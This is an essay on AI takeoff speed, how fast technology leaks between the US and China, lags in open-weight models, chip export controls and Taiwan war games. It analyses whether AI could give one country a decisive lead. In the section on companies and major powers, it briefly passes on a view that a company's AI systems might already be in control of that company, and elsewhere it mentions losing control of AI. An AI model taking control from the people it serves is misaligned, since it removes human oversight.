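If ideas do leak, the leader's stock of secrets stops growing once it loses them as fast as it adds them. With an average of *T* years of secrecy per idea, the stock levels off at *k* × *s* × *T*. For that to be at least 30:

average years of secrecy needed = 30 / (*k* × *s*)

| Speed of progress (*k*) | Share of new ideas kept private (*s*) | Years needed without leaks | Average years of secrecy needed with leaks |
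|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 27 | 30 |
| 10 | 30% | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 3 |
| 100 | 30% | 0.9 | 1 |

These formulas assume that rivals keep no secrets and that every idea is equally useful. A rival's independent rediscovery of an idea counts as a leak. The leader's share is also constant, whereas in Kokotajlo's model a project with more ideas finds new ones faster, so its share would tend to rise.

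The first row of the table looks hopeless for the leader, because few organisations could keep their discoveries secret for an average of 30 years, particularly discoveries their rivals badly wanted. The last row looks quite feasible, though leaks would still slow the leader somewhat. If its secrets lasted two years on average, and each was equally likely to leak at any moment, the leader would need about 15 months instead of 11 to reach 30 units.

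Speed matters less than the table first suggests. If nothing leaks, a leader that keeps 30% of new ideas to itself has to do so until the world has made as much progress as it would have made in 90 years at the old pace, whether that takes nine years or less than one. At 10%, the figure is 270 years. A fast takeoff doesn't reduce the amount of progress required, but it leaves less time for the leader's secrets to leak and for its rivals to respond.

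The higher values of *k* are also far above anything seen so far. METR found Anthropic's benchmark results improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but this measures progress in AI models, not technology in general. If all technology sped up twofold and the leader kept 30% of it, a decisive lead would take 45 years even without leaks.

### Whether copying would speed up too

All of this changes if copying speeds up along with invention. Suppose that secrets lasted ten years on average at the old pace, and that they leak *k* times as fast when progress is *k* times as fast. The two effects cancel, so a leader that keeps 30% of new ideas secret ends up with 3 units of secrets at any speed, no more than it started with. If invention became 100 times as fast and copying only ten times as fast, secrets would last a year on average, and the same leader's stock would level off at the threshold of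 30 units.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a formal model of a leader and a follower in a takeoff. The follower advances both through its own research and by learning from the leader. According to the paper, "Diffusion sets catch-up time, and speed keeps the lead." The leader wins if it reaches the end of the takeoff before the follower overtakes it.

Kokotajlo disagreed about how fast copying would be with Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how the world might handle advanced AI. In the comments on Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo repeated that leaks and spying happen at a human pace. He argued that even if China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still take about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product and work out how to make it.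 There would also be far fewer people to bribe once AI systems had replaced the human researchers. Davidson asked why AI should speed up inventing a product more than copying it, since the copier starts with extra clues and sometimes has the product itself.

They were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo was picturing a leader with superintelligent AI and a follower with only human engineers. He agreed that if both had similar AI, copying might become almost 100 times as fast too. A follower with somewhat older AI would be in between. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He accepted that the follower might well copy too slowly in that case, though it could catch up later if AI capability stopped growing before the leader had rebuilt its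 industry.

The exchange supports Kokotajlo's case for a fast takeoff more than his case for a gradual one. If capability doubles every month, a follower six months behind has very poor tools for copying. If it doubles once a year, the follower's AI is only slightly worse than the leader's and can help it copy nearly as fast as the leader invents. The leader in a gradual takeoff therefore can't assume that its rival will be slow, and would have to produce a large share of the progress itself or make copying difficult, for example by keeping the rival short of chips.

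### Growing larger than everyone else

A country could also gain a decisive lead by outgrowing its rivals economically, as Davidson discusses in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. AGI could change this, because a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output still. The larger its economy became, the faster it would grow.

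In the essay's simplest version, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ has grown after *t* years to:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *c* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

The constant *c* sets how strongly size increases growth. Take two economies of sizes 2 and 1, with *c* at 0.01, so that they begin by growing at 2% and 1% a year. The larger is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and eleven times after 45. There is no breakthrough at any point and neither country does anything to harm the other. (The formula gives the larger economy an infinite size after 50 years, so it can't hold for that long.)

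This is probably the purest case of a decisive lead without a fast takeoff, but it assumes that countries neither trade with nor copy each other. Once countries trade, they grow more like a single economy, and the rest of the world together can outgrow any country that produces less than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a similar change could take the United States to about 70%. The eightfold rise must be relative to everyone else's output, since eight times a quarter would be more than the whole world produces. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson thinks China might also come to produce more than half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

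The objection that worries him most is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Without that effort, he expects it to spread. AI workers would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human labour, most of which are outside the United States, so American companies would compete to sell their services abroad. German workers might build new kinds of robots in German factories on instructions from American AI, and Germany would then have the robots.

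American policy in 2026 doesn't look much like an effort to keep technology from the rest of the world. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which made some countries far richer than others, and describes how the administration is preparing for "American AI dominance". But the administration wants to establish that dominance partly through technology exports. A company can sell the use of an AI model without revealing how it works, so exporting and secrecy are compatible up to a point, though every customer can study the product. Restricting sales to China alone would be easier, and Davidson regards American controls on chip exports as the start of such an effort.

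### Companies and major powers

Christiano's disagreement with Kokotajlo was narrower than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano doubted that a company could pull far enough ahead in a gradual takeoff. But in a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He added that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as economic and technological progress accelerated.

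Much of the difference between companies and governments is financial. A company that keeps its best technology to itself gives up sales, and competitors that do sell can spend the proceeds on more research. In a booming AI economy, an investor who could afford the leading project one year might be unable to afford it the next. A government can tax the whole boom and spend the revenue on a secret programme. It can also forbid publication, restrict exports and put its discoveries into weapons without finding a customer.

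Kokotajlo thought a company might use advanced AI to gain control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, and that the company's own AI systems might already be in control of the company. This is a disagreement with Christiano about who might take over the world, and it is less relevant to Taiwan, where the likely opponents are already major powers.

So even Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, accepts that one country could gain a large enough technological advantage to win a war. Agreeing with him about takeoff is not enough reason to conclude that AI would leave the balance between the United States and China unchanged.

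The advantage needed in a war over Taiwan could also be much smaller than Kokotajlo's 30 years, which was meant to be enough to conquer the world, though nobody knows how much smaller. If one campaign took ten units of secret ideas and progress ran at ten times the old pace, a country that started with 3 units and kept 30% of new ideas would need about 2.3 years without leaks, instead of nine years. With leaks, its secrets would have to last a little over three years on average, instead of ten. It is much more believable that military secrets would last three years than ten, and progress at this speed wouldn't require a fast takeoff.

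But a country's share is harder to raise than these figures suggest. American AI companies keep secrets from one another as well as from China, and a discovery inside one company helps the US Navy only if the navy can get and use it. China would have secrets too. If the United States kept 30% of the world's new ideas to itself and China kept 20%, then on a simple count the American lead would grow as if the United States kept only 10% and China kept nothing, and the 2.3 years would become seven.

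## The view that technology spreads too fast for a lead to last

A leader can build up a decisive stock of secrets only if its rivals are slow to learn them, and many people who study AI think rivals learn too quickly. In 2026 the best AI models that anyone could download, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the best American ones. If that continues, the United States and China would have AI of similar quality in a war over Taiwan, and neither side's AI would decide the result.

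### Why being slightly behind may be good enough

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who want their country to race to AGI seem to assume that at some level N, AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone with weaker AI, even a rival at level N − 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is far from obvious, because AI at level 30 might be decisive against a rival at level 15 but not against one at level 29.

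The same lag in time leaves a follower further behind in capability when progress is faster. A follower seven months behind is about 15 levels behind if the leader climbs a level every two weeks, but three or four behind if each level takes two months. These levels are hypothetical, and nobody knows how many would make a lead decisive. But the spread of technology protects a follower only if its lag shrinks as progress gets faster.

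Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence could give its first developer a decisive military advantage only through an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability. If the gains came gradually, other states could run their own projects and stay roughly level. A country that developed superintelligence unimpeded might still pull ahead, but Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, partly because rivals who saw it coming could interfere.

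Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, points out that a rival only has to develop a counter to the leader's breakthrough, which usually takes less time than using the breakthrough to dominate everyone. This is less reassuring for Taiwan, because a rival may find a counter within a year, but a campaign could be over by then.

An older model can also be good enough for a cyberattack. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Better American models existed at the time, but they didn't protect people whose browsers were still out of date. China wouldn't need the world's best AI to break into a Taiwanese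 port's computers if the port was slow to install updates.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, because an intelligence explosion could carry the leader through many levels before anyone caught up. They mainly answer that an explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That may be a good reason to avoid an explosion, but it doesn't show that a rival could keep up with the leader during one.

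### How a follower learns what the leader knows

Methods spread fastest through publication. Once a company describes a method in a paper, every rival can start work on it the same day, though getting it to work may take weeks or months. American companies have become secretive about their best models. In 2023, OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Chinese companies often publish more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the big laboratories can copy their smaller rivals' methods too.

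An open-weight model gives the rival a finished product. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter it, and the developer can't take it back. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese AI laboratories release their models this way. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong argues that this openness helps Chinese companies stay near the frontier despite their shortage of chips, because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use.

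The best American models are closed, so China doesn't get the latest American advances by this route. But companies can lose control of a closed model. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023 and that other developers soon built a family of models on it.

Distillation lets a rival learn from a closed model by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. Anthropic competes with these companies, and neither figure measures how much of MiniMax's progress came from Claude.

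A distilled model can be very good in a narrow area and weaker elsewhere. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A slightly smaller model trained on its answers scored 94.3% and 62.1%. A much smaller one scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company match a broad range of the leader's abilities with several times less compute.

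Staff carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. An engineer whose contract forbids her to hand over documents still remembers which approaches failed. Abiri notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China. However, most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers also move in both directions between the leading companies and their smaller rivals.

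Espionage could let a follower catch up with the leader immediately, because a trained model is a file and a copy works as well as the original. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would stop even top-priority operations by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and think reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. But the leader would keep improving its models, so a country that stole the newest one once a year and made no other progress between thefts would be six months behind on average. It would also need the chips to run the model and people who knew how to improve it.

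A follower can buy or smuggle some of what it lacks. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad and use it immediately. They can also obtain smuggled chips, but smuggling is slower and its scale is hard to measure.

Discovering something independently gets easier once people know it is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies had reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), writes that many Chinese companies took only six months to get near the best open models.

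Even perfect information wouldn't eliminate the lag. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that understands a rival's new model on the day it is released, but then needs three months to train its own while the leader keeps improving its model. In a fast takeoff, such a delay could leave the follower many levels behind, unless AI also shortened training runs.

### How far behind the followers are

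Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and worked out when the best model of any kind had last been no better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag was six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

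For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at its release.

Over the same period the open models were 8 index points behind on average, which is the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So a lag of four months may understate the difference in what the models could do.

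*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only one kind of ability. AISI gave models 70 short hacking and security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

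AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would have needed about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, but V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't the best even when it was released. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it draws on only a few networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected real network would have. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

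For a war over Taiwan, China's lag behind the United States matters more than the lag of open models behind closed ones. The two lags have recently been similar, because the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data in the spring of 2026, Kimi K2.6, was open. Epoch AI has also compared the two countries directly, using the best models from each since 2023.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
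| Open and closed models, many tests (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese and American models, many tests (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months on average; 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks (AISI) | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, understanding photographs of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |

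Epoch AI's newer figures are higher than its average of four months, but each covers a single ability, so they don't show that the overall gap has grown.

### Whether the tests get the gap right

Public tests probably make the followers look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on a test whose questions they have seen, and open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public with private tests, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be closer to eight. The leading companies may also have better models that they haven't released, which no outside index can include.

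Other problems make the followers look worse than they are. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, so that the developer never sees the questions. Poor hosting can lower the scores. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adjust its tests to get their best performance. The AI newsletter Interconnects complains that Epoch AI and CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, give models very simple tools when testing their programming skill, instead of the tools the models have learned to use.

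In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 warns that "lag" can mean either how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now. All the measurements in the table are of the first kind, but the strategic question is about the second, which could be quite different if the leader has just made a large jump.

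That may have happened in 2026. In April, AISI tested two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and recorded some of its largest jumps ever in cyber ability. It cautions that its figure of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open model at its release, "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index in June, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then scored 60.

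Abiri concludes from the evidence that leads collapse. In a popular ranking based on users' votes, the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. But a test can't distinguish the best models once they score close to full marks, however different they are. These figures are also old, and more recent ones show China staying several months behind, though the gap varies.

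Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, made some observers doubt even that, and scaling01 wrote that the American lead was less clear than before. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and other practical tasks on which Anthropic built its business. A follower whose models can do most of the useful work may be close enough to the leader for many purposes.

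### Whether secrets could last long enough

A seven-month lag is far shorter than the years of secrecy that a decisive lead required in the earlier worked example. If the leader kept 30% of the world's new ideas secret for an average of seven months, technology would have to advance at about 170 times its old pace for the leader to dominate the world. It would have to advance at nearly 60 times its old pace for the leader to win one campaign, by the lower standard in that example. If secrets lasted 14 months, the longest lag between the two countries, both figures would halve.

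However, the time a follower takes to match a model doesn't measure how long the ideas behind it stay secret. Some of the leader's ideas may stay secret for years after rivals match the model that used them, because a follower can match its score through distillation, without discovering how the model works, or by a different method. An idea can also leak at once, but the follower may take a year to get the chips it needs to use it. Moreover, the measured lags are for AI models, whereas the secrets that win a battle may concern radar or submarine batteries.

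### What spreads slowly

Compute is much harder to copy than a model. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI concludes that smaller companies probably can't make up a tenfold difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models, though distillation could make the gap several times smaller. One sign is that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on training their final models, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy what worked.

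A shortage of chips would matter even if China had a perfect copy of the best American model. With a tenth of America's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies at once. Models that need fewer chips can make up for some of the shortage. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against $85 with the closed models it compared them to. But prices are a poor guide to how many chips a model needs, and V4-Pro also got less far in the attack.

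The United States has tried to preserve its advantage with export controls. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, made weaker versions for Chinese customers, and Washington later restricted those too. In December 2025 Trump partly reversed course, saying Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. But HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's sales forecast assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

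Abiri thinks the controls have done little to preserve the American lead. DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million to train a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 on the weaker H800 chips, though its total development costs were probably much higher. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents than before. But that extra effort doesn't show that China can make or buy enough good chips, which is its problem.

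Epoch AI thinks the difference in compute hasn't changed much so far, which could explain why the gap between the models hasn't either. It doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while China struggles to expand its own chip production. The head of Zhipu, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may actually be widening. After that, Epoch AI is much less sure, because China may learn to make better chips. (Most of the chips on the American side come from Taiwan, so a war could change all of this.)

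Tacit know-how, the knowledge people gain by doing something and can't fully write down, also spreads slowly. A paper on a new training method rarely lists everything its authors tried first. A company that has run dozens of very large training runs knows which faults to look for when one starts to fail. Its rivals can hire some of the people who know this, but a few engineers can't bring the whole organisation's experience with them. AI may weaken this barrier, since a good enough model could diagnose the faults itself.

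### Withheld models and pauses

A company can make distillation much harder by keeping its best model to itself, because rivals can't query it. It can also release a model while holding back its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI said it would let only a small group of testers use the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A Chinese company that distilled the public version would copy much less of its hacking ability.

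Withholding a model can therefore widen a company's real lead while its measured lead stays the same or shrinks. The company may keep using the model for its own research, and Epoch AI expects that running more of the best AI will give the leaders a growing advantage within a few years.

A laboratory's lead can shrink if it stops training or using its models. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 was too short to set it back much. In September the company announced a broader pause, covering the training and much of the use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in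 October.

If OpenAI paused for six months, it could lose its whole lead over its Chinese rivals. The American lead would shrink less if Anthropic and Google kept working. Anthropic released a new model that same month. Chinese companies might also slow down, since they would have fewer new American models to learn from. A pause by all the American laboratories would shrink the lead much more, unless China paused too.

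### Earlier attempts to keep technology from rivals

Britain spent more than a century trying to keep its industrial technology at home. From the early 18th century it punished people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and in the 1770s it began banning exports of textile machinery. It repealed the emigration laws in 1824 and the machinery bans in 1843. By then workers and smugglers had carried the technology to much of Europe and to the United States.

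The best-known of these workers is Samuel Slater, who sailed to America in 1789 after an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill. Merchants in Rhode Island already owned spinning machines based on Richard Arkwright's design, but they couldn't get them to work properly until Slater, who knew how to run them, rebuilt them. By the end of 1790 the machines were spinning cotton with water power.

The British bans, often cited as proof that secrecy fails, did fail eventually, but a working American copy of the machine Arkwright patented in 1769 took 21 years to appear. A shortage of skilled mechanics in America and a war also contributed to the delay. If technology advanced ten to a hundred times as fast as it did then, 21 years of progress would fit into two and a half months to two years. Today's AI lags are within that range, so even a short lag can cover a great deal of progress.

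The Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb much faster, testing its first in August 1949, about four years after the first American test in July 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. Much of the delay came from finding enough uranium and building reactors to turn it into plutonium. A country that stole an AI model but had too few chips would face a similar problem.

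During those four years only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it didn't dominate the world. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb of its own. The Americans and their allies broke the blockade by flying in food and coal, without using nuclear weapons. A four-year lead in a decisive technology gave the United States little help in a local dispute, partly because it had few bombs at first and wasn't willing to use them over Berlin.

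Modern weapons may be harder to copy than either spinning machines or early atomic bombs. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that a country can't make good copies without a strong scientific and industrial base of its own and long experience with similar systems. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*. China had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, and relied on Russian engines at first.

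China has since fitted the J-20 with engines of its own, so the barrier only delayed it. But 12 years is much longer than the lags between AI models. A model runs the same way on any suitable computer, but a spy can't copy the alloys, machine tools and workers that a jet engine depends on. If AI helped one country design a much better submarine, its rival might have equally good AI within a year and still take a decade to build a submarine to match.

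## The view that forces, geography and stockpiles decide a Taiwan war

If a better submarine takes ten years to build, however good the design, both sides would fight a war over Taiwan mostly with what they already have. The result would depend on things AGI can't supply quickly, such as troop ships, long-range missiles, submarines, air bases and the willingness of governments and their people to keep fighting.

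Distance is the most obvious factor. *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis* points out that Taiwan lies about 100 miles from the mainland, so China can fire thousands of missiles at it from home, while American forces have to cross the Pacific. But China would have to carry an army across the strait, which summer typhoons and strong winter winds make rough for much of the year. AGI might forecast the weather better, but it couldn't change it.

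### Why a perfect plan would still be costly

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that people exaggerate what AGI would do for an army. AGI could make better or faster decisions than human commanders, but he sees limits to both advantages.

Better decisions help less than one might expect because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. At rock, paper, scissors, a genius can't reliably beat someone who chooses at random. Even a perfect strategist would therefore lose some of the time. Weisiger's example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had realised sooner that it was coming through the Ardennes and sent troops there, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have found the best gamble available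 to Germany, but that plan could still have failed.

Modern firepower also makes it dangerous to gather a large force in one place, and defenders who spread out, hide and give ground slowly are very hard to break through. An AGI that could simulate the whole battle would find only "the cheapest route through prepared enemy defenses", and taking that route could still kill a great many people. Weisiger adds that a newly deployed military AGI might have blind spots, as today's AI does, and a determined enemy would look for them.

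Unpredictability protects the weaker player less than this suggests. Good poker players vary their play too, but in 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals, because even a small advantage adds up over 120,000 hands. A war over Taiwan would involve only a few decisions as large as when to sail and where to land, and bad luck could easily ruin the best choice. A better planner's advantage would be much more reliable across the thousands of small decisions, such as which missile to fire at which ship.

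Weisiger accepts that AGI could act faster than people, for example by directing drone swarms that overwhelm a local defence. But in Ukraine each new weapon has led the other side to develop a counter. As drones became more important, both armies invested in jamming and put up nets against them. Between strong opponents, no system lasts long at the front, so an army that relied on AGI would constantly need new drones, sensors and vehicles, and could act only as fast as it could replace them. He also thinks armies will get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI.

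His argument about prepared defences applies better on land than at sea, because troop ships can't dig in or hide behind a hill. Their exposure mostly helps whoever is defending Taiwan's beaches. But American ships and aircraft would also have to approach through a prepared defence, made up of China's missiles and air defences.

### What the war games found

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, has published two detailed war games about Taiwan, one on an invasion and the other on a blockade. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of an invasion set in 2026. Teams of experts gave the orders, and fixed rules determined the results. The designers studied the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how many troops China could land. They used weapons data to calculate,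 for example, how many ballistic missiles it takes to cover an airport. Each turn represented three and a half days, and most runs covered three or four weeks, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*.

The invasion always began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. China's navy then surrounded the island, and tens of thousands of soldiers crossed the strait. In the scenario the designers thought most likely, Taiwan's army held the Chinese troops near the beaches, while American submarines, bombers and fighters, often with Japanese help, soon crippled the fleet supplying them.

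In most scenarios Taiwan stayed outside Beijing's control, but with heavy losses on all sides. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and in three weeks it suffered about half as many casualties as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. Taiwan lost electricity and basic services. China lost much of its navy, and tens of thousands of its soldiers became prisoners.

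The number of victories says little about how likely China is to lose. The designers ran their most likely scenario only three times and used the other 21 runs to see what happened under different assumptions, so the total partly reflects which assumptions they chose to try. The conditions for success are more informative. Cancian and colleagues found four:

- Taiwan's troops have to hold the line.
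- American forces have to join the fighting quickly, because China could isolate the island for weeks or months, and nobody could send in weapons as they do to Ukraine.
- The United States has to be able to fight from its bases in Japan.
- It needs enough long-range missiles to hit the Chinese fleet hard from a safe distance.

Vermilion China suggests that Taiwan might fall in less than ten weeks if the Chinese fleet could keep landing fresh troops. Whether that happens depends heavily on decisions in Washington and Tokyo, which no amount of military AI would determine.

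How well American forces protect themselves also matters. In the CSIS game, 90% of aircraft losses happened on the ground. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick describe a shorter exercise for the House of Representatives' committee on China, in which the American side had spread its forces out and given its bases advanced defences. Most of those forces survived the first three days, but by then China had more than 30,000 troops on Taiwan. The players got through only six days of war, so the exercise doesn't show who would have won.

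### How soon the missiles would run out

In the CSIS games, the United States used up all or nearly all of its long-range standoff missiles in three weeks of war, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Expends Most Long-Range Standoff Munitions in Weeks in CSIS Wargames*. Aircraft can launch these missiles from outside the reach of most air defences. The stock included more than 4,000 JASSMs, designed mainly for targets on land, and about 200 LRASMs, designed to hit ships. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* puts the number of LRASMs at fewer than 250, against a requirement of more than 1,000. Heritage is a conservative think tank that wants a larger military, but its count is close to Defense Daily's.

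CSBA's *Beyond Precision* (2023), from another American defence think tank, estimates that attacking a whole invasion force in the strait would take from 600 to more than 2,400 anti-ship weapons. If better AI doubled the share of missiles that hit, 250 LRASMs would score as many hits as 500 do now, still fewer than the low estimate. AI could not double that share if more than half of the missiles already hit. However, torpedoes and other missiles would help, and the United States might not have to hit every ship.

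The American campaign against Iran in 2026 made the shortage worse. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* reports heavy use of JASSMs, Tomahawk cruise missiles and the interceptors that defend bases against missiles. Ships also can't reload their missile launchers at sea and may need weeks to sail to port and back.

Running low on missiles might not end the war, however. The American think tank SCSP (2024) points out that both sides in the American Civil War and the First World War soon used up their peacetime ammunition. Shortages reduced the fighting for up to a year, until factories caught up, and the wars continued. In a war that long, using AI to speed up missile production could matter more than using it to aim the missiles. But China might already have taken Taipei before new missiles arrived.

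### What a blockade would test

CSIS's second game simulates a blockade of Taiwan in 2028 (Cancian, *Lights Out?*, 2025). CSIS ran it 26 times, and each run covered 20 weeks of game time. Defense News reports that China's actions ranged from coast guard ships stopping and searching merchant vessels to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases (*A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns*, 2025). The designers also varied whether Japan fought, how deadly China's missiles were, how well Taiwan had protected its infrastructure, and whether it had bought extra cargo ships for convoys.

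Taiwan's weak point was energy, because it imports nearly all its fuel. Electricity could fall enough to stop all manufacturing, including production of the chips that much of the world's AI depends on. But a blockade was risky for China too, because in almost every scenario it was likely to grow into a larger conflict, according to Taiwan News. Cancian warns that it could lead to the greatest naval battles since the Second World War.

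The outcomes of these runs depended in large part on preparations made in the years before the war, such as whether Taiwan had fuel tanks, protected power stations and cargo ships. An AI that arrived halfway through a blockade could advise the government on rationing electricity, but it would be too late to build another gas terminal.

### How capable China's forces are

China's forces last fought a sizeable war in 1979, against Vietnam, and did badly. Analysts disagree about how much has changed. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China can't conquer Taiwan and probably won't be able to soon. He thinks China's most serious shortage is ships to land troops.

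In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) replies that counting only the navy's landing ships is misleading. China has modified civilian ferries so that amphibious armoured vehicles can drive straight from them into the sea. It has built floating bridges for unloading ships without a port and practised with civilian landing craft, which it has in large numbers. It has also strengthened dozens of air bases against attack and built up the missile forces it could use against American ships and bases. Shugart argues that doubts about China's chances don't justify confidence that an invasion would fail, though he doesn't claim that it would succeed.

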